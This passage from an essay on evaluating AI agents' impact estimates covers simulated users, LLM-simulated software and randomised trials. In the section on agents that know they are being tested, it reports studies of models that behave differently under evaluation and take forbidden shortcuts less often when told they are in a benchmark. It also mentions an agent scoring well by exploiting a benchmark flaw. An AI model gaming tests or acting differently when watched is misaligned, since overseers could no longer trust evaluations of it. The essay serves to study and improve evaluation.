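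MedAgentBench would be a poor basis for scoring impact because it discards everything the agent writes. Suppose the agent records a blood pressure and estimates that the patient's record will contain one more reading than if it had done nothing. That would be true in a real clinic, but in MedAgentBench the record is the same whether or not the agent acts. Scoring by the difference in state would therefore give an impact of zero and count the estimate as wrong. The highest score would go to an agent that had learned that the system discards its entries.

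Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that a simplification is harmless exactly when the developers disclose it where the agent can see it. In an impact test, disclosure makes the score fair, because an agent that knows the system discards changes can correctly estimate that its impact is zero. But the test still shows nothing about clinics. To learn about clinics, the testers would have to make the tool save the reading, which is probably a small job compared with building the rest of the environment. They can also run the audit's basic check themselves, because they already have snapshots and a way to compare them.

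### Simulated customers who are too helpful

Many test environments use a language model to play the customer or colleague, but there is no documentation to correct it against, as there is for a tool. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how well such simulators work for customer service. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and then had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent.

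The similarity index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how customers give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to mistakes. The other two measure whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the simulator rates the agent as people do. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when different groups of people were compared with each other.

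Real customers were brief and often annoyed. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o as a simulated customer, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulators also tended to supply order numbers and other details before anyone asked, which made the agent's work easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

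If a task requires changing a booking, doing nothing fails whether the customer is real or simulated. The simulator therefore adds no error to the no-action branch, and subtracting that branch doesn't reduce the error in the agent's success rate. If every task were like this, the simulator that most inflates the success rate would overstate the agent's effect on success by the full 14.2 points.

Simulated users can also understate an agent's success rate. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of complicated instructions. Asking a simulator to behave more like a person didn't reliably help. In a trial on 50 tasks, new instructions based on the study's findings made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

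### Simulated customers who don't leave

The people in that study were playing assigned roles. Someone told to return a pair of shoes doesn't decide whether to keep them, so the comparison can't show whether simulators make decisions as people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations in which people made real decisions. A Chinese matchmaking service had an AI sales agent talk to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

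Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to some point and had it generate the parent's next message. A second model then rated both the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 points too high for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 points too high for those who didn't. Parents who didn't pay resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. For example, when a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price.

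Telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested reduced the average error from +0.24 to −0.04. But the gap between the two groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29, because the simulator showed less interest for both groups and now underestimated the parents who paid. A tester who checked only the average would have wrongly concluded that the instruction had fixed the simulator.

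The error also depended on what the sales agent had just done:

| Agent's previous message | Real parents considering a purchase | Simulated parents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | +1.2 points |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | +29.9 points |

The simulated users, like the colleague in the earlier example, are too easily persuaded. If the rows are read as two branches, pitching instead of asking appears to raise interest by 70.5 points in the simulated replies and 41.8 points in the real ones. The agent pitched and asked questions at different points in different conversations, so the rows aren't true branches, and even 41.8 isn't the causal effect of a pitch. The simulator's error doesn't depend on reading the rows as branches, because Chen compared real and simulated replies to identical histories. The study covers one service in one country, and a language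 model judged the messages, although a judge from a different model family found the same pattern.

If testers scored an agent's estimates against such customers, the agent would learn to greatly overestimate how well persuasion works. It might then tell a sales manager that it's worth sending one more pitch to somebody who has already lost interest.

### Letting a language model simulate the software

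Some developers also have a language model stand in for the software. The model reads the agent's command and makes up the reply, so nobody has to write the program. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at this under generous conditions. For each of 400 commands, the model received the complete current state and the tool's source code. It had to predict the tool's reply and every resulting change in the state, and the researchers compared its predictions with the results of running the code.

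When the command changed nothing, the models got the state right 99% to 100% of the time on average. When it changed something, they got the whole state right only 10% to 23% of the time. With five or more changes, most models were right less than 12% of the time.

The models' replies were much more accurate than the states they produced. GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply to 82% of the state-changing commands, but produced the right state for only 21%. An agent in such an environment could read a correct confirmation and have no sign that the stored records were wrong. When a command involved three or more changes, at least half of the wrong states from each of four models came with a perfect reply.

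This pattern is close to the worst possible for an impact test. The simulation is nearly perfect when nothing changes and usually wrong when the agent changes something, so the errors can't cancel between the two branches. The no-action branch can also be wrong if it contains a noon job, since the model would then have to simulate the job's deletions.

The scoring was strict, though, because a single wrong field made the whole state count as wrong. Some fields held clock times that nobody could predict without running the code, and a tester would normally leave those fields out. The models also answered without extended reasoning, and newer models may do better.

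Simple worlds are easier to predict. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, cites a study in which trained models predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in structured games such as ALFWorld. Even at that accuracy, if errors are independent, only about 37% of 100-step runs would contain no mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Li and colleagues also describe an alternative in which the language model writes a program that acts as the environment. The program can contain mistakes, but it applies the same rules in both branches, and testers can inspect and repair it. It seems sensible to let ordinary code track files, bookings and money, and to use language models only to simulate the people.

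### When the agent knows it is being tested

Even a perfectly faithful environment could mislead testers if the agent behaves differently in tests than in real use. The identity above doesn't cover this error, because it comes from the agent's behaviour and not from how the world responds.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Testers can look for such suspicions in an agent's written reasoning, but this may become less reliable. A December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are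 weakening.

Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what an agent does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. A correct description raised its success rate and an incorrect one lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

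*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), suggests a stronger reaction in one newer model. Adding a line that the environment belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The results come from one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. They also contradict Hsu and Arnesen less than they seem to, because the added line reveals part of the test's purpose.

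These studies measured actions and did not collect impact estimates, but suspicion could distort such estimates in at least two ways. The agent might search for a hidden noon job because it expects a trick, and so appear more careful than it would in ordinary use. Or it might decide that the colleague is a language model and predict how a language model would react to the reminder. That second estimate could score very well in the test but be useless in an office, where the colleague is a person.

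Testers can ask the agent to estimate its impact in "this environment" and in "the same situation in a real office". If it says 50 points for the first and 20 for the second, it has probably noticed that the simulated colleague is too easily persuaded. Testers can also restore the same snapshot with and without a line saying it is a test, and see whether the estimates change. This comparison doesn't show how the agent would behave if it believed the situation was real, because it may suspect a test either way.

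Building a test from real usage data makes it harder for an agent to recognise. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests unreleased models on samples of real conversations that users had with earlier ones. An impact test could similarly use a snapshot of a real office, taken with its owner's permission and with outside services replaced by copies. It also helps to make the question about impact part of the product. If the agent always has to give an estimate before a person approves a deletion, it can't tell from the request whether it is being tested.

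### Whether a rough simulation is good enough for comparisons

Developers who use simulators can reasonably reply that they often want to know which of two agents is better, and a simulator that adds 14 points to every agent's success rate still ranks them correctly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

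The argument is weaker for impact estimates than for success rates. Suppose agents A and B estimate an effect as a and b, and the testers score them by squared error against an effect τ. The difference between their scores is

(a − τ)² − (b − τ)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2τ).

The ranking of two agents depends on which side of the midpoint between their estimates, (a + b)/2, the effect lies. Suppose A estimates 20 points and B estimates 50, so the midpoint is 35. The real effect of the reminder is 20, so A is better. A simulator with an effect of 30 overstates the real effect by half, but A still wins. With the easily persuaded colleague, the simulated effect is 50, so B wins. Both agents faced the same simulator, but its error didn't cancel because it moved the right answer from A's estimate to B's.

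A rough simulation can therefore separate agents whose estimates are far apart on the same side of the truth, such as 25 and 90 when the real and simulated effects are both below 50. It can't reliably separate two agents whose estimates are both accurate.

Even comparisons of success rates need checking, since a simulated user may not treat all agents alike. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users and tested whether existing quality measures detected them. One fault made the user excuse a particular agent's mistakes. Others made it approve broken work, stop too early or pursue the wrong goal. Three of the four sets of measures detected five or six of the faults, and the fourth, the index by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, detected none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores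 and ranks.

The measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose caught all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence because they designed both the faults and the measures. Some of their scores also improved when the simulated user stopped too early, because their normal simulator talked for longer than real users do and cutting it off made the conversations look more realistic.

Their other result is more favorable to the reply. They tried six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, games and similar projects. The simulator that best reproduced real users' ranking of the agents wasn't the one that behaved most like real users, so a simulator can apparently rank agents well without being especially lifelike. But they could show this only because they had a ranking from real users to compare it with.

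The reply's other claim, that a simulation can expose failures, is stronger. If the agent has read the schedule and still attributes the noon job's deletions to itself, it has reasoned wrongly, however realistic the folder is. Testers only have to rule out that the environment caused the failure, as it would in MedAgentBench. Repeating the case in a second environment or working through it by hand is usually enough.

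Success in a simulated environment is harder to interpret than failure. An agent that correctly estimates its effect on cooperative simulated customers hasn't shown that it can do so for real customers who stop answering. Its success is stronger evidence if the environment runs the same software as the real office. A sandbox's file system deletes files just as a laptop's does, so accuracy in estimating effects on files should carry over to real use much better than accuracy in estimating effects on people.

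### Measuring how well the results carry over

The most direct way to find out is a randomised trial on a sample of real actions. LaLonde used a trial in this way to check estimates of the effect of job training. Each time the agent asks to send a reminder, it first estimates the impact. A random draw then determines whether the system sends the reminder or holds it until the horizon, and the testers record whether the report arrived. The trial is suitable only for actions that are harmless both to take and to delay, and the people involved should have agreed to it.

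Each real action has only one branch, but the testers can still score the estimates. Let Y be the outcome, Z the result of the draw, and c any number fixed in advance. For each action they calculate

W = 2(Y − c) if the action went ahead, and W = −2(Y − c) if it didn't.

Both results are equally likely, so the average of W over the draw is

½ · 2(Y(1) − c) − ½ · 2(Y(0) − c) = Y(1) − Y(0).

W is a very noisy but unbiased estimate of the effect, so the testers can score an agent's estimate q with (q − W)², just as they would score it against the measured difference between two simulated branches. In the long run, the more accurate of two agents still gets the better score.

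For the reminder, with Y equal to 1 if the report arrives and c set to 0.5, W is always 1 or −1 and its variance is 0.96. It takes about 369 real reminders to show at the usual 95% level that the correct estimate of 0.2 beats "no effect". A simulation with separate random draws takes 185 pairs, or 370 runs, but these take minutes and don't require waiting for a report.

A trial of single actions works badly when the actions affect each other. If half of a team gets reminders, the other half will hear about the deadline from them. A staged rollout avoids this by giving the agent to whole teams at different times. With 12 teams, three might start each month in random order, so that in the second month six teams have the agent and six don't. The order has to be random because the keenest teams would otherwise go first, and they may be better at meeting deadlines anyway. A rollout also lets the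 developers stop before the agent reaches everybody. But 12 teams give only a rough estimate, and it measures the effect of having the agent for a month rather than the effect of any single reminder. The testers would therefore have to ask the agent to estimate its effect over a month, and simulate the whole month.

Real results can also show which part of a simulation is wrong. The testers save a snapshot before each action in the trial, run both branches in the simulator later, and compare each real outcome with the simulated branch that matches it. Suppose they find:

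| | Reports that arrived in real use | In the simulation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder sent | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| Reminder held back | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The actions that went ahead give one of the two errors in the identity, and the held actions give the other. Because actions were held at random, the difference between these errors is the error in the average simulated effect. Here the testers should change how the simulated colleague reacts to a reminder and leave the colleague's ordinary habits alone. If they had compared only the reminders that went out, they couldn't have known whether the colleague was too easily persuaded or just too punctual, and only the first fault would have distorted the effect.

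Testers who have corrected a simulator in this way need to check it with new actions, since it will fit the ones they used to correct it. They also need some real cases for each kind of action that matters, because a simulator that is accurate about reminders may still be wrong about refunds.
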